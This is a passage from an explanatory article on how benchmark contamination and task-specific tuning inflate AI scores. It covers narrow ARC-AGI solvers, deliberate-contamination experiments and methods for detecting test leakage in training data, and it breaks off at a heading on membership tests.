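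ARC Prize repeated the whole procedure, including training, on hidden puzzles. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports 32% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The ARC-AGI-1 score is about 8 points below the public one, a drop of 1.6 standard errors. The odds ratio between the public and hidden scores is about 1.4, close to o3's. ARC Prize would have expected a hidden ARC-AGI-1 score of around 10% or less if HRM had overfitted the public set.

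The retest did undermine the comparison with o3-mini. Wang and colleagues took the large models' scores from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses semi-private puzzles, but measured HRM on public ones. On the semi-private puzzles, HRM scored 32%, slightly below o3-mini's 34.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. HRM's score was still remarkable for a network of its size.

ARC Prize then removed or replaced parts of the system to find out what produced the score:

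- An ordinary network of the same size, put in place of the two modules, came within about 5 points of HRM.
- Adding one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Refinement mattered more during training than during the test.
- Training on only the evaluation puzzles' examples, without the other 560 puzzles, lowered the score from 41% to 31%.
- Using 300 variants of each puzzle worked almost as well as 1,000, and 30 variants came within 4% of the best result.

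HRM's hierarchy therefore contributed little. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also concludes that the hierarchy is not the core factor, and reports a modified HRM that raises accuracy on very hard Sudokus from 54.5% to 96.9%.

The training-data experiment is the most relevant to tuning. HRM kept about three-quarters of its score without the extra practice puzzles. Some of that may still have come from practice, because training on some of the 400 evaluation puzzles can help with others. ARC Prize guessed that training on one puzzle at a time would give about 21%, as it does for CompressARC. If so, roughly half of HRM's original score came from learning each puzzle separately, and the other half came from practice on other puzzles.

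### The Tiny Recursive Model

Four months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM into a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which repeatedly revises a draft answer and a set of internal notes. She reported that it has 7 million parameters and trained it on the same kind of data as HRM, again with 1,000 variants per puzzle. Her table gives these scores, with two attempts at each answer. The TRM and HRM figures are for public evaluation puzzles.

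| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 27-million-parameter network | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 66.7% | 16.0% |

TRM is narrow. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, and the best design varied by puzzle. One version solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus but none of the mazes, and the version that solved 85.3% of the mazes did worse on the Sudokus. Given TRM's performance on ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37% on that benchmark would, on its own, be little evidence of general capability.

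ARC Prize retrained TRM and lists scores of 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in *trm arc prize verification*. That page describes the released networks as trained for the public evaluation sets but does not specify which set was used for the two scores. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) gives a clearer hidden-set result for ARC-AGI-2. McGovern trained a TRM on 1,280 public puzzles for 48 hours, then adapted it to the competition's puzzles within the permitted computing time. The adapted model scored 10% on the public set and 6.67% on the semi-private set, a difference of about four puzzles out of 120.

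Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined ARC Prize's version of TRM on the 400 public puzzles. It scored 40% when it voted over 1,000 variants of each puzzle and 29.25% with a single attempt at the original, so about a quarter of the score came from extra computation at test time. Recursion, the model's repeated revision of its answer, added little after the first step, raising accuracy from 38.25% to about 40.5%.

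When the researchers replaced the puzzle codes with a blank or random code, accuracy fell to zero. They suggest that the code works like a key for looking up a stored procedure. This failure is less serious than it sounds if TRM, like HRM, receives only a code and one grid. The code then carries everything TRM has learned about the rule, and a person who saw a test grid without the examples would fail too. The finding still confirms that TRM cannot work out an unfamiliar puzzle on the spot.

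TRM's size is also disputed. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the blogger mvakde argues that the figure of 7 million parameters is misleading because it excludes more than 100 million weights that store the puzzle codes. mvakde also reports matching TRM's performance without recursion. Even if mvakde is right about the count, TRM is tiny next to a large language model, and its value as a control depends more on its narrowness than on its size.

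### Agents for ARC-AGI-3

Before the full release of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize ran a 30-day contest on three hidden preview games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists seven leading agents, three of which used a language model. The score measures how efficiently an agent completes levels compared with people.

| Agent | Method | Score | Levels completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small image network | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
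| Fluxonian | Language model with a custom command language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Blind Squirrel | Rules and a map of visited states | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play with a language model | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 3.70% | 1 | 79 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of visited states | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Rules | 2.24% | 11 | 39,881 |

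StochasticGoose learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those more often. It won without any description of a goal, using about 14,000 actions for each level it completed, while Fluxonian used about 2,400. A score of 12% on these games was therefore not evidence of reasoning. But the comparison is not a fair test of language models in general, because these were amateur agents and one of them barely ran.

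ARC Prize concluded that random search could solve some preview games too easily, and it built a check against random play into the design of the full benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in which a random player takes up to a million steps in a game. The designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they accepted some luck on the introductory levels. On the first level of one public game, random play wins once in 355 tries. The scoring also squares efficiency, so an agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for the level.

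The first prizes awarded on the full benchmark, for work up to June 30, 2026, all went to agents built around small general language models. The winning agent, which ARC Prize describes as a successor to StochasticGoose, came from Tufa Labs. It used a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to write and run Python code that investigated each game. The second- and third-placed agents gave Google's Gemma pictures of the game and prompted it for the next moves. Tufa Labs found that its agent did worse with hand-made tools and improved with better underlying models.

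The same team won with a narrow method in 2025 and with a general model in 2026, which suggests that the redesign removed much of the advantage of blind search. But the template that ARC Prize gave entrants also encouraged the change, because it already included a language model. The second and third winners built on that template.

These agents scored highly by the end of the 2026 competition. ARC Prize announced on December 4 that Tufa Labs had won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for a system that ran a compressed 176-billion-parameter Qwen model for nine hours on one graphics card, without internet access. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000 according to ARC Prize.

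Each of these agents contains a general language model, so none can serve as a control that lacks broad ability. They do show how high a smaller model can score with preparation for one benchmark. A score of 62.7% is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that Astra is more capable than the model Frieder used. The competition and the semi-private set also use different hidden games, so the 10-point lead is only a rough comparison.

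### Replaying human moves

ARC Prize's replay script is the extreme case of a narrow solver. It scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it cannot perceive a game or plan, and it would be useless on a game without a recording. Recordings of the public games are easy to get, since along with *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize released 342 of these, showing step by step how people played the 25 games.

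ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a "Human Intelligence Harness", probably the same script, at 95.3% on the public games, without explaining why the figure is below 100%. It also lists two agents, Tycho at 100% and Retrodict at 99.9%, that use general models to form and test theories about each game. The agents may well work as their developers describe, but a reader can't confirm this from the public scores and would need to inspect the agents' code and records of play, or test them on hidden games.

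### Answering without the question

Language researchers used a similar control before ARC-AGI existed. They removed part of each question and checked whether a system could still answer correctly. If it could, the benchmark contained clues unrelated to the intended skill.

The best-known example comes from natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. It was right about 67% of the time on one large dataset and 53% on another. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored about 35%. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues. For example, they often wrote contradictions by adding words like "nobody" or "no".

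The equivalent for multiple-choice tests is to show the answer choices without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger did this with four language models and three datasets in *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024). The models beat always choosing the most common answer letter in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 points. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Turner and Kurzeja showed that a short decision tree could score 79.6% on its multiple-choice version with the question hidden. A model's score of 80% on that version is therefore very little evidence of its truthfulness.

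Like other narrow solvers, this control can show that a model is able to exploit a clue, but not that it needs the clue to answer. Balepur and colleagues found no evidence that memorization alone explained their results, and that the models could sometimes work out the missing question. Doing so takes ability, even if it is not the ability the test was meant to measure, so a good choices-only score is better evidence of a flaw in the benchmark than in the model.

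### Matching the control to the model

A narrow solver is most informative when it had the same training material as the general model. HRM and the December 2024 version of o3 come fairly close to this. HRM trained on all 400 public training puzzles, including the 300 or so that OpenAI had used for o3, and on other puzzles as well. Yet it scored less than half as much as o3 on the same semi-private puzzles. Training a small network without other knowledge on those 300 puzzles would therefore not have been enough to produce most of o3's score. But a large model may learn more from the same puzzles, so we cannot tell from this comparison exactly how many points o3 gained from them.

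Computation is harder to match. HRM cost $1.48 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, about 1/3,000 of ARC Prize's estimate for o3's most expensive run. Competition rules also limit computing time, so NVARC's method, which scored 24%, might score higher with Opus 4.5's budget. A narrow solver's score is therefore a lower limit on what specialization can achieve.

The absence of a good narrow solver means little if nobody has tried to build one. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, so it was reasonable at the time to think that specialized solvers would struggle to score far above 24% on ARC-AGI-2 under the contest's limits. When Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, the gap between its score and NVARC's looked like strong evidence that Opus 5 relied on more than known narrow methods.

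Five months later that gap had closed. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using a system that runs offline. How much this weakens the evidence from Opus 5 depends on what produced Chen's score. The score would show that a system without broad ability can reach 90% if it came from a system like HRM, but not if it came mostly from a general language model, as Frieder's 87.22% on the competition leaderboard did.

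Even a perfectly matched narrow solver would show only that a narrow method can solve the task. A general model may reach the same answers by another method. An evaluator could check this by changing the puzzles so that the narrow method fails but the task stays fair. HRM can handle only the puzzle codes and types of variation that were in its training data, so the evaluator could give both systems new puzzles without retraining, or describe the grids in words. A general model that kept its score would have to be using a method that HRM lacks.

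## Experiments that train models on the test or on similar tasks

To measure how much tuning adds to a particular model's score, researchers train that model twice, once with the test questions or similar tasks in the data and once without. If nothing else differs, the gap between the two scores is the effect of the exposure, apart from chance. A narrow solver shows only how much tuning can raise the score of a different system. Only someone who controls a model's training can run these experiments, so most of them use open models much smaller than the ones in launch tables.

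### Giving every model the same practice

Researchers can't remove the practice on test-like tasks that a model has already had, but they can give every model more. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this with 56 base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding question-and-answer exercises or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. This is close to task-family tuning, and they consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

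The procedure had four steps:

1. Test each model as released on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.
2. Fine-tune every model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. For MMLU this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems.
3. Test all the models again.
4. Compare models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to early training.

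Newer models had often used more computation, so the comparison had to allow for that. The researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

*A* = *r* + *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *A* is accuracy, *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computation used in training, and *c* is the level at which scores begin to rise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. Before the shared practice, *θ* was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Afterwards it was less than 1 point on both, because the older models gained much more from the practice.

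The researchers also created such a lead on purpose. They fine-tuned only the older models, which then beat the copies that had not been fine-tuned by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Training both groups further removed the lead again.

They then varied the format of the questions. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. In the "cloze" format, the prompt leaves out the options, and the model's answer is whichever option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The table includes HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI.

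| Test | Gap between newer and older models, as released | Gap after shared practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7 points | Under 1 |
| MMLU, cloze | Under 1 | Not needed |
| ARC-Challenge, multiple choice | 12 points | About 1 |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze | Under 1 | Not needed |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11 points | About 1 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | About 1 | Not needed |

The questions are the same in both formats, so newer models that had memorized them should have done better in both, but they did better only when they had to pick a letter. On these tests, at least, their advantage came from being better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than from greater knowledge.

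Shared practice gives every model enough tuning that the difference between two models no longer depends on it, though each score still includes the tuning. Newer models may still have been better overall, since *θ* leaves out any gain from extra computation. Meta's Llama 3 8B also closely matched the older Llama 2 70B for similar training computation, and it is far cheaper to run because it has a ninth of the parameters.

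Equal GSM8K scores after training also don't prove equal ability before it, because working through 600,000 mathematics problems may have taught the older models skills they lacked. The MMLU result is less open to this objection, because the older models kept up with the newer ones in the cloze format without any practice.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models do no better than guessing, and scores start to climb only above a certain model size. Researchers call this emergence, and some have read it as a sign that larger models acquire abilities without warning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained the older models on practice questions and tested them repeatedly during the process. As released, these models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly the scale of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. After training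 on 64,000 practice questions, they began to beat guessing at about one-twentieth of that computation, the scale of a 410-million-parameter model.

MMLU scores also rose more smoothly with computation after practice. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63% before practice. Small models evidently had some of the knowledge already but could not yet handle the format. One earlier explanation for sudden jumps was the all-or-nothing scoring of answers, but MMLU scores still rose sharply under a measure that gives partial credit for confidence. A sudden jump in a developer's chart may therefore show when its models learned to take that kind of test.

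### Rankings after equal practice

If unequal practice distorts comparisons, equal practice should make different benchmarks' rankings of models more similar. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, checked this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, then tested each of the resulting 1,464 models on the same benchmark's test questions.

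They measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average *τ* rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before the practice and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, *τ* rose from 0.55, only slightly above the initial average, to 0.84.

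Fine-tuning could create this agreement by overwriting the differences between the models. However, the researchers also measured how well each base model, before fine-tuning, predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent for any of the models to have trained on. The resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (*τ* of 0.78), so fine-tuning seems to have revealed a difference that already existed. For models with chat training, *τ* was only 0.51.

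The rise in agreement may partly reflect the choice of benchmarks and models. The researchers dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any fair test would rank the largest above the smallest. At launch, developers usually compare similar models whose scores differ by a few points, and agreement may be lower for those comparisons.

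The method also needs training questions, which many recent benchmarks lack, and a model that outsiders can fine-tune. Some commercial providers do not easily allow fine-tuning. Even when they do, a customer who wants to use a model as sold still needs its score without the extra training, because the method measures how well models perform after they have all had the same practice.

### Putting the test into the training data

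Other researchers contaminate a model deliberately and measure the gain. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on data with questions from seven benchmarks scattered through it, some appearing 4 times and others up to 144 times. They kept 10,000 similar questions out of the data for comparison, and removed near-duplicates so that one question could not help with another. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (the Chinchilla ratio, a common rule of thumb for efficient training).

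| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 93% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

Larger models gained more from a few copies of a question. Four copies added 6 points to the smallest model's score and 16 to the largest's. The researchers estimate from the 774-million-parameter model's result that a single copy could add up to 3 points, although 10,000 leaked questions would make up only 0.003% of that model's training data.

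A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly with only a slight preference for the right option, but to solve a mathematics problem it must write out a whole solution, which is harder to memorize. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's 5,000-problem test set. Models trained with 10 copies or fewer scored close to those trained with none, but at around 100 copies scores jumped close to the maximum. A hundred copies are about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training data, much more than an accidental leak would normally add.

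These models had memorized the text without learning any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero at every level of contamination they tested. Raising the temperature, a setting that adds randomness to the choice of each word, from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but only halved those of lightly contaminated ones. One wrong word can make a model lose its place in a memorized solution, and longer solutions give more chances for such an error.

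Fine-tuning on even a small amount of leaked test data can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. A version fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks scored 53.3%, and a third version, fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, scored 61.2%. About 3,700 leaked examples thus produced more than half the improvement that came from 80 times as much clean data. The effect varies widely by model and benchmark. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) reports gains of 2 to 79 points from intensive fine-tuning on test questions.

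### Whether the gain fades

Models forget leaked questions if they train on enough new data afterward. Bordt and colleagues gave a 124-million-parameter model up to 144 copies of each question in one early stretch of training. After the model trained on further clean data equal to five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, its advantage on those questions had disappeared. Many modern models train on much more data than the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Llama 3 70B used over ten times that amount, so its developers could have leaked a benchmark early in training with no visible effect on the final score.

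The effect of test copies lasts longer when they are spread throughout training. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Four copies raised the model's score by only about 1 point, compared with 16 for the similar-sized model in the earlier study, but 144 copies still raised it by 19.

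Timing also mattered in translation. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) inserted test sentences and their reference translations into the training data of two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They scored the models' translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. In one run with early exposure, the larger model's score rose to about 70, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. The final gain was larger with late exposure than with early exposure, and largest when the copies were spread evenly through training. Fine-tuning comes at the end of training, so fine-tuning experiments probably overstate the effect of an earlier leak.

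The translation study also found that contamination raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by up to 30 BLEU points, 2.5 times as much as the smaller model's. But the models also differed in how long they trained relative to their size. Both trained on the same 325 billion tokens, which is about 16 times the Chinchilla amount for the small model and only twice the Chinchilla amount for the large one. The small model therefore had far more clean data, relative to its size, to dilute the contamination. Frontier models combine great size, which would increase the gain from contamination, with very long training, which would reduce it.

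### Near-duplicates that filters miss

Developers usually search their training data for runs of words shared with test questions and delete the matches. This misses reworded questions, as happened with the GPQA questions in Soofi S's data, and different questions with the same solution. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* calls these semantic duplicates. In the training data of Olmo 3, the researchers found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs. They ran published filters on these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 11% of the duplicates for a competitive-programming benchmark and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

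More thorough checks are possible for small datasets, but they would be much harder for trillions of tokens. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for shared text, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

To measure the effect, the soft-contamination researchers split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on one half of each. They trained it on either exact copies or new variants of the questions, with worked solutions by Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Then they tested the model on both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR tests reasoning about short stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The table gives the changes in score, in percentage points.

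| Training material | Half used for training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +22 | +21 | −1 |
| MuSR, variants | +20 to +22 | +20 to +22 | 0 to +2 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +12 | +7 | −1 |
| ZebraLogic, variants | −9 to +2 | −9 to 0 | −1 to +1 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +17 | +2 | −6 |
| MBPP, variants | +9 | +7 | +12 |

On MuSR, Olmo 3 improved as much on questions it had never seen in any form as on those whose duplicates it had trained on, so a hidden set drawn from the same benchmark would have shown no gap. However, the model may have learned a better way of reasoning about such stories from a stronger model's worked solutions. That would still be task-family tuning, but the duplicates would explain less of the improvement.

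In a further experiment, the researchers included four variants of each practised question among 10,000 training examples, which they considered a realistic dose. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than versions trained on clean data. Calling the dose realistic is generous, because the rate came from MBPP, whose simple programming exercises are common online, whereas Olmo 3's post-training data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. The variants of the 125 practised questions made up 5% of the data, and over ten passes the models saw variants of each question 40 times. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because its clean version got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

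Contamination may matter less for rankings than for scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared models' performance on original and reworded questions. It calibrated this comparison on 74 versions of Llama 2, some fine-tuned on leaked test questions and others only on legitimate training questions, then applied it to 47 public models. Contamination raised the public models' scores but seldom changed their order. This is compatible with the large shifts that equal practice produced, because practice on a task raises scores on original and reworded questions alike, so the comparison does not detect its effect.

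### Covering a whole space of puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that training on millions of generated puzzles has had the same effect on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that practice puzzles need not match the hidden ones exactly, because current reasoning models can adapt to puzzles some distance from anything in their training. If the practice puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles densely enough, the model has little left to work out.

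A hypothetical example shows why the number of practice puzzles matters so much. Suppose each puzzle combines 3 of 50 basic concepts. There are 19,600 possible combinations, so a million random practice puzzles would cover each about 50 times. If each puzzle combined 6 concepts, there would be nearly 16 million combinations, and a million puzzles would cover only about 6% of them. A model trained on those puzzles would have to solve the rest by recombining what it knew, which is closer to what the benchmark is meant to test. Coverage also depends on the variety of the puzzles, since a model that generates them from the same few concepts could produce millions and still leave large gaps.

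The claim that this happened to frontier models is an inference. The Foundation's published evidence is that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code without being told it, which suggests the model was familiar with the puzzles but doesn't show how much it had practised on them. *ARC Prize 2025* says the Foundation cannot tell how much such training raised scores, or whether developers did it deliberately. It also says the change partly reflects real progress, because older models could not have adapted even to slightly different puzzles.

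Training on extra practice puzzles helped both NVARC's solver and HRM, which shows that training on similar tasks can raise a small system's score. The MuSR result is clearer evidence because the researchers knew exactly what the model had been trained on.

### How far practice transfers

If training on similar tasks also made models better at other things, that would be a reason to trust the higher score. Experiments so far mostly find gains on closely related benchmarks. Training on variants of MBPP problems raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, from 55% to 67%. That gain is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned models on their MMLU practice set, the gap between newer and older models closed on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag as well, which are also multiple-choice benchmarks.

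Training on a task can also improve a model's performance on harder versions of it. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of their model's training data with synthetic arithmetic word problems. The model became much better at such problems, and slightly but significantly better at ones that needed more steps than any it was trained on.

Transfer was weaker elsewhere. Practice on MuSR and ZebraLogic did not improve scores on the related benchmarks, though neither was a good test of transfer. Olmo 3 scored close to guessing on the detective stories paired with MuSR, so a small improvement in reasoning might not have raised its score. ZebraLogic's logic puzzles were paired with science questions, a different kind of task. The translation study had a better control, the following year's test for the same language pairs. Models that had seen the 2023 sentences with their translations gained up to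 26 BLEU points more on that test than on the 2024 one, so most of the largest gains came from memorization.

### Applying the results to a published score

Experiments like these show how exposure to a test can affect a model's score. Estimating how it affected a particular developer's score requires knowing how many copies of the test were in the training data, when they appeared and how much training followed. Large developers rarely publish these details. Four copies of a test added 16 points in one model and 1 point in another of nearly the same size, so a reader can infer very little from knowing only that a benchmark leaked four times. The largest model trained from random weights in the experiments described here had 8 billion parameters.

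A developer could run the comparison on its own model without a second full training run. Kocyigit and colleagues saved a partly trained model and continued training it several times, with and without the test data, which cut total computation by 54%. A developer could do the same with and without a set of practice tasks to measure how many points those tasks added on the benchmark and on unrelated work.

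## Traces of the benchmark in training data and model outputs

Unlike the researchers in the training experiments, outsiders don't know what most released models were trained on. Depending on the access the developer gives them, they can look for traces of a benchmark in the training data, in the probabilities the model assigns to text, or in the model's answers.

A trace can be evidence about three claims: that the model saw the benchmark during training (exposure), that seeing it raised the score (effect), and that the developer wanted this to happen (intent). Most traces are evidence only of exposure.

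### Shared runs of words

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test questions, usually by looking for runs of words that appear in both. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* lists the rules that several developers have used, including a shared run of 13 words for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

Matching on short runs of words produces false positives. *Skywork-Math* (2024), a report on a family of mathematics models, describes a trial filter that deleted any practice problem sharing ten words in a row with a test question. It removed many unrelated problems, because a stock opening that introduces two nonzero real numbers can be ten words long. The developers settled on runs of 30 words.

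A check that requires a longer run of matching words will miss more copies, and even a 13-word run is easy to break. Replacing the 10th and 20th words of a 30-word question leaves no matching run longer than ten words, and translating the question breaks every run.

Some developers also use overlap to estimate how much contamination raised their scores. For the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba removed every test question that shared 13 tokens in a row with the training data and scored its models on the rest. The scores stayed about the same, and Alibaba concluded that contamination had little effect. But the remaining questions may include some that the models had seen in reworded form, and the removed ones may include some they had not seen, since common equations and snippets of code also trigger the filter. Both errors would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the effect.

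### Matching by meaning

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches for near-copies as well as exact ones. It compares every ten-token stretch of a question with 1.4 trillion tokens of web text, counts words of similar meaning as matches, and flags the question if at least 80% of the stretches have a match. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, and the looser search added 36. The researchers read all 36 and judged that 18 were near-copies, 11 were the same problem with details such as numbers changed, and 7 were false alarms. The method compares single words and can't match "U.S." with "United States", so the small increase doesn't show that rewording is rare.

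A still looser search turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. *Soft Contamination* used embeddings to search Olmo 3's data. Similarity alone was a poor guide. For the programming test MBPP, only 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches had the same solution as the test question. The researchers therefore had one Gemini model check whether each pair were duplicates and a stronger one recheck the pairs it accepted. On 190 pairs that people had labelled, the first model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates.

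That error rate matters because each question has 100 candidates. The paper reports that 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, have at least one duplicate among their 100 closest matches. If the rechecked judgments still had a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, and the errors were independent, false alarms alone would produce that figure. However, they cannot explain why the single closest match was a duplicate for 28% of the problems. The paper also counts a training example as a duplicate if it solves a more general version of the task. By that definition, almost any large collection of code contains duplicates of basic exercises, such as flattening a nested list.

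The same search found word-for-word copies of about half of the 1,000 ZebraLogic puzzles in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage, which proves exposure. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the paper attributes the rise to the leak. But the score had also risen by 10 points in the previous stage, whose data contained none of the puzzles. The leak added at most 4.5 points, unless the score would otherwise have fallen in the last stage. There is no sign that the leak was intentional, because the Olmo team had published the data for anyone to inspect and has since fixed the error.

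### The order of the questions

Most developers keep their training data private. If outsiders can see how much probability a model assigns to text, they can still use the order of a benchmark's questions to test whether it has seen the benchmark. A model that trained on the published file may have learned which question follows which.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. The evaluator measures the probability of the whole benchmark in its published order, then in *m* random orders, and calculates

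*p* = (1 + number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one) / (*m* + 1)

The test assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that the benchmark's owner was equally likely to publish them in any order. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order is one more shuffle and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 other shuffles, it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. This is true whatever the model's other tendencies, so the *p*-value is valid without a clean model or a set of unseen questions for comparison.

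Reaching very small *p*-values this way would take an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore split the benchmark into pieces and calculate, for each piece *i*,

*s*ᵢ = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

A *t*-test then checks whether the average *s*ᵢ is above zero by more than chance would allow.

To find out how sensitive the contamination test is, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times, each with a *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁰, but none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, the detection threshold was around four copies. The method can therefore miss a leak that matters, since even one copy may add a few points to a small model's score.

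Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks. The lowest *p*-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In about 30 tests, chance would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time, and the researchers treat the result as borderline. They found no evidence of contamination for Mistral-7B on GSM8K (*p* = 0.51), although most Mistral models later scored lower on the newly written GSM1k problems than on GSM8K. Training on similar problems, or on copies of the GSM8K questions in a different order, could explain both the high *p*-value and the lower GSM1k scores.

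The test also misses reworded questions, and it gives false alarms if the owner sorted or numbered the questions. It needs probabilities that many commercial services don't provide. A low *p*-value is strong evidence of exposure, but it does not measure how much the exposure changed the score.

### Membership tests

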